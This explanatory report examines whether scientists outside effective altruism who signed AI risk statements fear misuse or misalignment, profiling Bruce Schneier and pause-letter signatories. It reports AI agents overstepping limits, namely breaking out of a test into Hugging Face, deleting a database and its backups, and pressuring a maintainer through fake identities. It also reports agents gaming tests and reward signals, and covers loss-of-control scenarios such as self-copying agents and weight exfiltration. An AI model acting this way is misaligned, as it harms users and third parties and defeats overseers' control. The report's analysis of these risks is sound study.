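# Misuse or Misalignment: What Scientists Outside Effective Altruism Fear When They Sign AI Risk Statements

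## What the scientists signed, and how misuse differs from misalignment

Since March 2023, well over a thousand professors and researchers have signed public statements about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Three have drawn most of the attention. An open letter in March 2023 (the pause letter) called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI models. The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published in May 2023, concerned the risk of human extinction. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work.

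Some signers worry most about misuse, in which people use AI to make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or repress a population. Others worry most about misalignment, in which AI systems act on goals nobody gave them. A signature alone rarely shows which of these worries a signer more, and the three texts differ in how much they clarify it.

### The three texts

The first statement was the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop on their own.

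The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the open letter calling for a pause, in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. At the time of the FAQ, the signatories included over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives. Prominent signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures.

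The letter addresses the causes of AI risk mostly through four rhetorical questions, about whether we should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. Only propaganda comes close to deliberate harm by people, and even there the machines do the flooding. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or state repression. It also asks researchers to make AI systems more "aligned" and "loyal", which are remedies for systems that do something other than what people want. The letter therefore leans toward AI systems themselves as the danger, though it doesn't explain how control would be lost.

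The institute does discuss misuse in its answers to questions, published on 31 March. It says malicious actors can use current systems, and cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a drug-discovery model to generate candidate biochemical weapons. But it opens with a disclaimer that the answers may not reflect the signatories' views, and acknowledges that some signatories disagree with parts of the letter itself, so signing the letter doesn't imply agreement with the answers.

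The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. It holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like work on other dangers to whole societies, and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Roose's New York Times article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), reported more than 350 signatories and described them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and scholars of pandemics, nuclear technology and climate. Several winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. The heads of OpenAI,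 Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

The sentence mentions extinction, a word the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about even though he signed, but doesn't say what would cause it. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics don't identify a cause either, since nuclear war is something people do to each other with weapons that work as designed, while most pandemics have begun without anyone intending them. People who fear bioterrorism and people who fear runaway machines can therefore both sign without reservation. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted a text short enough for people who disagree about specific risks to sign.

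Hendrycks's own comments from that spring, which were not part of the statement the scientists signed, support different readings of whether misuse is an extinction risk. In the press release he listed "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" separately from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. On that reading, the extinction risk comes from the AI systems themselves, and misuse is a nearer, smaller problem. A few weeks later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) listed malicious use first among the sources of possible catastrophe, ahead of competitive races, accidents inside organisations and "rogue AIs". They wrote that engineered pandemics from AI-assisted biological weapons could threaten humanity's existence, so the statement's organiser also saw misuse as a possible cause of extinction.

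The Future of Life Institute again acted as organiser for the Superintelligence Statement, which came out on 22 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour. Its signatories are the most mixed of the three groups and include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, most of which must be from people who are not scientists.

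The paragraph of context above the call lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment through losses of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and possible extinction. Some of these could involve misuse, since "national security risks" could cover an enemy state armed with superintelligence, and a government could be responsible for lost civil liberties. The call itself, though, depends on whether anyone can build such a system "safely and controllably", and a misaligned system would take away that control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release under a later web date, quotes Bengio as wanting systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". This is good evidence that Bengio had both dangers in mind, but very little evidence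 about anyone else on the list.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask, as when a hacker uses one to help attack a power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses much the same example but defines misuse more narrowly, as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company deciding how to guard its product, but it would leave out a government that builds its own surveillance system and uses it exactly as planned to crush dissent. The wider definition is better here because some signatories fear precisely that.

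Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means to a goal, that its makers and users did not intend. It can happen without malice or malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, with the coin in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training was indistinguishable from learning to fetch a coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

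Misalignment can also start with the goal that developers set. If they reward something that only roughly tracks what they want, the system may get better at earning the reward without getting better at what they want. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

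Misalignment covers unintended means as well as unintended goals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had pursued their goal by breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which no one had asked them to do.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto so many servers that its owners cannot shut down all the copies. According to Bengio and colleagues, a catastrophe of this kind would require three things: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to cause harm. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the tendency, but someone could also instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they think people should not control AI. Hendrycks and colleagues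 classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use.

A scientist who says "we could lose control" in an interview has described a situation, possibly without saying what would cause it. People could also lose control more slowly, even if nobody attacks and no system resists human control, by handing over more and more decisions until they can't take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately.

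Misuse and misalignment also overlap in practice. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They still keep the two categories apart because the defences differ. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors by guarding the weights against theft, training the model to refuse, vetting users and watching for suspicious requests. Against misalignment, the developer tries to give the model the right aims through supervision and training, and then limits what it could do if that failed.

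Preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as a person, could be catastrophic through either misalignment or misuse. An AGI that reliably does what people want would also help people who want terrible things. They think alignment methods that avoid this trade-off are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, it matters in practice which of the two risks a signatory wants reduced.

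### More urgent and worse are separate judgements

Many scientists say that misuse is the pressing problem but that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people and keep it, would be the greater disaster. These claims can be consistent, because urgency is how soon a harm could arrive and how soon someone has to act, while severity is how bad the harm would be. Probability is a third quantity, and the glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines risk as the combination of probability and severity.

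Suppose, using invented numbers, that a virologist thinks there is a 10 percent chance in the next five years of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and a 1 percent chance over the next thirty years of a takeover that kills all eight billion. The attack is sooner and ten times as probable, so the virologist can reasonably call it more urgent and spend this year's effort on it, while still recognizing that the takeover would be eight thousand times as deadly. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 100,000 expected deaths for the attack and 80 million for the takeover.

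Suppose the virologist gives the takeover a one in 100,000 chance. Its expected deaths fall to 80,000, fewer than the attack's, though it would still be the worse event. Ranking by severity therefore also differs from ranking by expected harm. A person who thinks takeover would be the worst thing imaginable, but too improbable to bother with, does not fear it in any useful sense.

Russell raised concerns about both misuse and misalignment. In an interview about the pause letter, Gizmodo reported Russell's view that the threat of weaponised disinformation already applied to the chatbots of the day, but that "the most important concern" was a race between companies that risked the loss of human control. Counting only the harms Russell described as already happening would therefore misidentify what Russell feared most.

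### Who counts as outside effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began this century. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning, and then act on the answer, for instance when choosing a career or charity. They aim to give everyone's interests equal weight. The movement's main causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare and risks that could kill a large part of humanity, such as AI. The movement has wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), founded by Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, part of it to research on AI risk.

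If concern about AI catastrophe had spread mainly through one movement and its money, a long list of signatures would be weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the signatories would have got the idea from the same place. A scientist who reached it from cryptography or the study of epidemics adds more. Three questions test for this:

- **Identity.** Does the person call themselves an effective altruist, or have a role in the movement's organisations?
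- **Route.** Did they come to the concern through the movement?
- **Funding.** Does their work depend on its donors?

A signatory counts as outside EA only if the answer to all three questions is clearly no, and a clear yes to any of them rules the person out. Many answers fall in between. Russell spoke at the movement's 2015 conference in California, but that doesn't make him a member. A professor may have one EA grant among a dozen others and would carry on without it. How someone came to the argument is the hardest to establish, since people pick up ideas from books and colleagues and seldom record where they first met them. When the tie is partial, it is sensible to count the person as outside EA and state the tie, so that a stricter reader can exclude them.

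Signing a statement does not in itself tie a scientist to effective altruism, whoever organised it. But when people sign their own organisation's text, their signatures are not evidence of how far the worry has spread. Examples are Hendrycks, who signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Jaan Tallinn, who signed the pause letter and whom SiliconANGLE identifies as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

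Heads of AI companies form a separate group, regardless of their links to EA. As Roose observed, they were warning about a technology they were racing to build. The warning may be sincere, but it also advertises the product's power, and critics at the time suspected that the companies wanted regulation that large firms could afford and newcomers couldn't. Whatever their motives, their words are poor evidence of what scientists without such a stake believe. The Center for AI Safety doesn't separate the two groups. It lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic under "AI Scientists" and Hellman under "Other Notable Figures". Scientists who work for a company without running it, such as Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, belong with the other scientists, as long as their employer is stated next to their name.

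### The rule for sorting signatories

This report classifies each person by their main fear, meaning the threat they rank as the worst catastrophe and consider a real possibility.

| Class | What the person's own words show |
|---|---|
| Misuse first | Deliberate harm by people is the worst threat |
| Misalignment first | AI systems acting against the intentions of their makers and users are the worst threat |
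| Both | The two are level, or both are catastrophic and the person declines to rank them |
| Something else | Another danger is the worst, such as a race between states, accidents or gradual dependence on AI |
| No clear record | The person signed but left no usable ranking |

Urgency is recorded in a separate note. Someone who calls bioterrorism the most pressing danger and takeover the worst one belongs under misalignment first, with a note that they consider misuse more urgent. How often a person mentions a danger does not affect the class, because interviewers choose many of the questions and recent news prompts many of the answers.

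Only a person's own dated interviews, testimony or writing count as evidence. Joint documents don't qualify. For example, Hinton and Russell are both senior advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, but its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved. If someone has changed their mind, their latest clear ranking of the two risks determines their class. The earlier ranking is kept beside it, with its date, because they may have signed in 2023 for reasons they no longer hold.

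Statements about loss of control are classified by the cause the speaker gives. The fear counts as misuse if the speaker blames a person who means harm, and as something else if the speaker describes people gradually giving up decisions. Often the speaker gives no cause, and then the fear counts as misalignment, because that is what most people in the field mean by "loss of control". This is a judgement call, and it probably makes the misalignment group somewhat larger than a stricter reading would.

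## Bruce Schneier, who signed but does not expect extinction

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer who teaches public policy at Harvard. He came to AI through computer security, not effective altruism. He signed the Statement on AI Risk, but two days after its publication he wrote that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He has written about AI ever since, and his archive, *Essays* (Schneier, 2026), lists more than 40 pieces between January and the start of October 2026, most of them on AI. These pieces make it possible to follow his views closely, though his views aren't always consistent.

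### What he thought the sentence said

Schneier's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June 2023, begins with his surprise at the headlines about extinction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He thought the risk was like those of pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic, and he had taken the statement to mean that. He had thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was a very low bar. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and not on the comparison, and finished by saying he should learn not to sign group statements. He regretted signing, but did not ask in the post for his name to be removed.

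He also explained that he'd had in mind his April 2023 talk at the RSA Conference, a large meeting of the security industry, where he said that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of governance. With technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, he said, "misaligned incentives and hacking" could have catastrophic consequences. In a talk about governance, the misaligned incentives are those of people and institutions, so the sentence isn't about AI systems with the wrong goals, though a keyword search might classify it under misalignment.

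The post quotes a passage from his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he said he was "less worried about AI" and saw the fear of it mostly as a reflection of our own society. He argued that the technologies leading up to AI already carry most of the danger. Most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of those of robot soldiers in autonomous weapons. He also repeated a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that grumpy and annoying machines will arrive long before malevolent ones, and concluded that people would see any new risks coming.

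Schneier could be "less worried" and still make a comparison with nuclear war because he did fear catastrophe from AI and robots, which act on the physical world and are open to "class breaks". A class break requires an attacker, who uses one flaw to defeat every copy of a system at once, such as every car of one model. Schneier also endorsed an essay in which Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that runaway AI is a way off and that harm from power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations deserves more weight.

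Schneier's 2023 views belong primarily under misuse, though the evidence is fairly thin. He never ranked the dangers, but those he stressed came mainly from people: hackers, governments and companies.

### The endorsement of 2025

Two years later Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On its face, his endorsement looks like a change of mind.

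MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* has the full text of Schneier's carefully worded endorsement, in which he called the book "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". He added that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments" and should work to make the future with AI more beneficial than harmful. He didn't say whether he was a skeptic or a believer. Other endorsers went much further. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, called it the most important book of the decade.

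The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book also carries a shortened version of Schneier's endorsement, which keeps only the first sentence and omits the one that leaves room for a reader, or an endorser, to remain a skeptic. Even in full, the endorsement is weak evidence that his view changed, because "very real risks" is compatible with what he wrote in 2023 and he recommended the argument without accepting its conclusion.

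### The genie argument

Schneier's 2026 essays are better evidence. They concern AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email, spending money or running code. In June, he wrote in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that nobody has a foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks, and that nobody can stop the models from causing incidental harm during harmless ones. He called this a "species-level problem". He suggested that an agent told to book a flight on a sold-out plane might hack the airline, though as far as he knew nothing of the kind had happened yet. An example came in July, when two OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

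Schneier developed the argument with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, most fully in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026). People never state all the conditions on a request. If you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, because your friend knows what you mean. An AI agent may not know, and you can't list all the exceptions because there is no end to them. The agent can therefore behave like the genie of folklore, which grants a wish in a way the wisher regrets.

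When voice assistants misunderstood people, the result was annoying but seldom dangerous. According to Schneier and Raghavan, misunderstandings are more dangerous now because of the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and lets it take many steps without checking back.

They describe two patterns. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, does the wrong thing because it takes a request literally. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. A "golem" genie does what you wanted but causes harm in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out the real ones. They exclude plain failures, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when you asked for the third's, and prompt injection, in which someone tricks the AI into doing something it shouldn't. The remaining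 cases involve a cooperative user, a system working on the user's request, and a result the user didn't want.

Some of the cases have already happened. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

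Their proposed "genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent departs from what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. Testers would put agents in walled-off copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that can't be done honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and vary the harness to find out which limits work. They would also have to check that the agent does the job, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

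This is a misalignment worry, and Schneier and Raghavan themselves place the problem under "the general theme of alignment". A golem genie uses means that nobody intended, and a Dionysus genie pursues a goal that nobody had in mind. They call the "paper-clip maximizer" the ultimate golem genie, after an old thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the world into them.

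### How a genie differs from a takeover

People who fear takeover start from the same gap between what people want and what a system does, but they also assume that the system will pursue its goal over a long period and become capable enough to defeat the people who try to stop it. They assume, too, that it will find that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with its goal, as they would with almost any other. Schneier's argument doesn't depend on these assumptions, because a system can do harm in a single task, and that harm might be as minor as a cancelled phone plan.

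In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan predict that agents will get better at avoiding this behaviour, just as they got better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier was gloomier in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), which he wrote alone two days after that essay first appeared. He argued that genies will always be possible because people always leave part of a goal unstated. The two views are compatible if the failures become rarer but never stop.

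His remedy separates him further from people who fear takeover. In the same essay he called pauses in AI research, export controls and mandatory kill switches "all futile", since they rarely apply worldwide and anyone can download a capable open model. He wanted defenders to have the best AI instead. That is reasonable for someone who expects a long run of serious but survivable attacks, but anyone who thinks a single misaligned system could kill everyone would find better defence a poor substitute for not building it.

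The genie argument's weak point is that it puts most of the blame on missing context. Schneier wrote that the model in the Hugging Face case "didn't understand the difference" between solving the test and stealing the answers. If that is the problem, better understanding should help. But in August, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he discussed a hacking challenge that Britain's AI Security Institute had run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software and used fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

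Schneier counted this as genie behaviour too. It fits the definition, but it's hard to see it as an innocent misreading, because inventing people to pressure the person whose approval you need takes some grasp of what that person would otherwise decide. A system could get better at working out what people want without becoming more inclined to respect it. If that happens, there is less reason to expect improvement than Schneier and Raghavan suggest.

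Schneier still thinks AI could do great harm. His *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), an essay of 9 November adapted from a talk in August, extends the idea of hacking from computer code to any set of rules. A tax loophole is a hack because the rules permit it, but the people who wrote them neither expected nor wanted it. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests and went undetected for years. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might come up with the same cheat without anyone at the company knowing. Schneier thinks AI systems will do this to financial regulations and political systems as well. The danger is that institutions stop working as intended, which could be a catastrophe, though far short of extinction.

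### Dictators who automate their officials

Schneier also kept writing about deliberate harm. In July he and the law scholar Jon Penney warned that AI surveillance would chill social progress. On 1 October *Foreign Affairs* published "The AI Autocrat", which he wrote with the political scientist Seva Gunitsky.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains the argument. No dictator can rule alone, but capable subordinates are also the best able to mount a coup. Dictators therefore tend to choose loyal mediocrities, and their states govern badly. AI offers a way around this tradeoff, by watching officials more closely or replacing them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from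 the bureaucrats it was watching. As for replacement, the head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and noted with satisfaction that such anchors won't get arrested.

A dictator who relies on AI systems depends on engineers whose work he can't judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that came to install and depose emperors. The engineers could hold back a warning for a few hours during a coup, or adjust which threats the software flags, and nobody in the palace would notice.

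This is a worry about misuse, in the broad sense that includes misuse by governments. The AI does as it is told, and the threat to the ruler comes from other people. Gunitsky considers whether AI could run itself, but doubts that it could in the foreseeable future.

### Misuse first in 2023, both in 2026

The pieces Schneier wrote alone are the safest basis for classifying him in 2026, but two of them conflict. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (30 September 2026), he complained that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies themselves. He thought the press had exaggerated recent incidents, such as an Australian case in which an agent got around a website's controls to download a file that was already public. He accepted that AI systems sometimes attack networks on their own, but he was "much more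 worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about the technology acting autonomously.

In the November essay, Schneier compares a person who tells an AI to find loopholes with an AI that exploits them unasked. Here, however, he calls both dangerous but the second "worse because we might never know it happened". The essay came out after the September post but is based on a talk that preceded the post, so it's hard to call either one his latest view. They also address slightly different questions. "More worried" can reflect likelihood as well as severity, and the September post concerns cyberattacks, while the November essay covers rules of every kind.

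"Both" is the best label for Schneier in 2026, with a note that human hackers worry him more. A reader could reasonably choose "something else" by giving more weight to two other pieces. The subheading of a July essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders calls the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "society's greatest risk", though editors often write subheadings. On 30 November, in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), Schneier wrote that whether AI supports or diminishes human agency depends mostly on the economic system around it, but that piece is about democracy and doesn't rank catastrophes.

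Schneier's views have changed less since 2023 than the two labels suggest. He says he began writing in 2021 about AI systems that hack on their own, an idea he then considered "mostly still science fiction, but not stupid science fiction". That was before he signed, and by 2026 he thought it was starting to happen.

When Schneier signed in 2023, he denied that AI posed any risk of extinction, so it would have been wrong to cite his signature as evidence that he feared extinction through either misalignment or misuse. Leaving him out as a skeptic would also have been misleading, because he put AI in the same category as nuclear weapons. In 2026, listing him under misuse alone would leave out what he says about genies. He does now count as someone worried about misalignment, but that does not mean he expects a takeover or supports a pause.

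## An interview study of the first pause-letter signatories

Schneier wasn't unusual in signing a warning he only partly agreed with. In the spring of 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), reported that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause and that most did not foresee the kind of catastrophe the letter warned about. The study is small, but it covers people whose names gave the letter credibility and whom reporters rarely quoted.

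### The sample and the questions

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also wrote to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they expected mail from an MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent. They spoke to 21 people, and signatories without time for an interview could fill in one of two online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, so the findings aren't only about scientists.

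The longer form had 20 questions. Some were open-ended, such as what made the person nervous about AI, and ten asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The shorter form had the same ten rating questions and a space for comments. For example, people rated how much they agreed that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that its signatories were largely unified, and that AGI was likely within a lifetime. The last statement they rated on both forms was that "unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI".

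Struckman and Kupiec could hardly have asked about misalignment and misuse more directly, but they published the ratings only as charts in an appendix and did not discuss them. Even a lopsided result would be hard to interpret. If only people who skipped the interview filled in a form, the chart is based on about 16 answers. "Concern" could mean urgency or severity. Someone who worried most about jobs could not say so, and a middle rating could mean that the two dangers are equally bad or that neither matters much.

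### Signing without expecting an apocalypse

The main finding is that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Those words come from one anonymous signatory, and Struckman and Kupiec applied them to most of the others without giving a count. In a later, shorter account of the study, they made a milder claim, that existential risk was not the primary concern of many interviewees. These claims differ, because a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else, and the milder one is safer to rely on.

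Several signatories disliked the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and an anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI lab at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average this one matched what he believed.

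The signatories mostly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, hoped that regulators would act. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. All the contributors agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, a much weaker claim than that AI might kill everyone.

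Struckman and Kupiec mostly contrast existential fears with worries about the present, as people did when arguing about the letter at the time. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging conflict, partly about identity, between people concerned with AI's existing social effects and people concerned with the future risks of powerful systems, and treats this as a false choice. Misuse and misalignment can each be a present or a future concern. Misuse, for example, includes phishing today and could include an engineered plague in the future, so knowing that a signatory cares about present harms doesn't show whether they fear misuse or misalignment.

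### From opaque models to lost jobs

Nearly all the interviewees' worries started from nobody fully understanding how large AI models work inside. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, said that developers were building systems too complex to understand and control, and that people might use them anyway in ways that directly affect human lives. Struckman and Kupiec argue that this opacity makes it harder to tell a system what people want. They give the example of an AI that is told to maximise its score in a racing game and drives in circles collecting coins.

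Winfield called all this "bad engineering" and asked his interviewer to imagine a railway company that wanted to "move fast and break things". Others described it similarly. Interviewees often mentioned misalignment, but mostly as a defect that makes products unsafe and seldom as a reason to expect a takeover.

The misuse they described was also mostly limited in scale. Several people feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. John Edwards of Aston Business School worried that disinformation could get so bad that nobody would believe anything they didn't hear face to face. These deliberate harms could be serious, but they fall far short of mass death. It would be wrong to count Vardi's remark as a fear of catastrophic misuse. Phishing could in principle be the first step in an attack on a power grid,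 but he didn't make that argument.

Most interviewees brought up jobs. Rosman doubted that society could retrain the newly unemployed quickly enough, and thought a large group with no stake in society's success might turn to violence. Alessandro Perilli, who had worked on a major automation product at the software company Red Hat, said he had never felt that technology seriously threatened jobs until now. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of the people who screen violent material for online platforms. A few signatories worried that people would become too attached to chatbots.

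Most of these worries concern neither misuse nor misalignment. When a company automates an office and dismisses the staff, the software does what the company wants, so it isn't misaligned. The company is trying to save money, not to hurt anyone, so it isn't misuse either. The same applies to Vardi's complaint that algorithms choose whatever content earns the most profit and leave people seeing "different realities". In both cases the harm is a by-product of a system that works as its owner intended. People who fear this most belong under "something else", because their fear is definite but has a different cause.

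### Vardi, Koppel, Rosman, Isola and Barto

James Koppel, who founded a business that trains software engineers, worried most about extinction. He thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough to stop. Struckman and Kupiec don't record how he thought extinction would happen. The most likely label for his view is "misalignment first", but this is inferred from their description of misalignment as the driving force behind arguments for existential risk.

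Vardi told the interviewers that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger", but he didn't say whether doomsday would come later. Even so, he was one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Support for a drastic remedy therefore doesn't reliably show whether someone expects extinction.

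Vardi later also signed the Statement on AI Risk. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, an interview online by April 2026, Shapira pressed him for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity by 2050. Vardi didn't want to give a number. He eventually agreed to "less than one percent", but said such figures come out of thin air. He thought people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology reach the point of deciding to get rid of them.

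He summed up his forecast as "screwed" but not doomed. He expects a wave of automation in low-skill office work, followed by the kind of political resentment that the loss of factory jobs has already produced. He also fears that young people who always have AI to lean on will never learn to think hard, and he refuses to use it for his own writing. Over a thousand years, he thinks humanity is doomed unless it changes how it lives on a finite planet, but that argument concerns technology and economic growth in general.

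Vardi clearly belongs in the "something else" class, although he signed a statement about extinction. His signature isn't necessarily inconsistent with his views, because even a risk of extinction somewhat below 1 percent could deserve to be a global priority. Koppel would have stopped development over a 1 percent risk. Vardi's figure may not be far below that, but he treats extinction as very unlikely and focuses on jobs.

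Rosman described the widest range of deliberate harm. He said a criminal could clone someone's voice from a short recording and demand a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened. At the other extreme, people might use AI to produce "toxic agents that could kill large amounts of people". He cited an experiment in which researchers had used language models to synthesise ibuprofen, and worried that others could use the same methods to make dangerous substances.

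The toxic agents are the clearest example of catastrophic misuse that Struckman and Kupiec recorded. Rosman's preferred remedy, keeping the largest models out of the public's hands, also fits a fear of misuse. But he also said that developers might have only one chance to get advanced AI right, which sounds more like a worry about the systems themselves. He didn't rank these dangers, so his main fear is unclear, though his comments lean towards misuse.

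Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, did rank his concerns, saying he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". He thought it almost certain that many countries would adapt AI models for war and that the resulting advantage would create an arms race. This is misuse in the broad sense, because a government that uses an AI weapon as designed is causing harm on purpose. Isola described the arms race as a consequence of weaponization, though a reader could choose "something else" because of it.

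Andrew Barto was worried about badly specified objectives. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by trial and error with rewards, and taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His worry, much the same as Schneier's about genies, is that a system will meet an objective as written in a way nobody foresaw. He discusses it in the last section of his textbook on reinforcement learning, where he refers to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener was writing decades before effective altruism existed, so a scientist could easily reach this worry without help from the movement.

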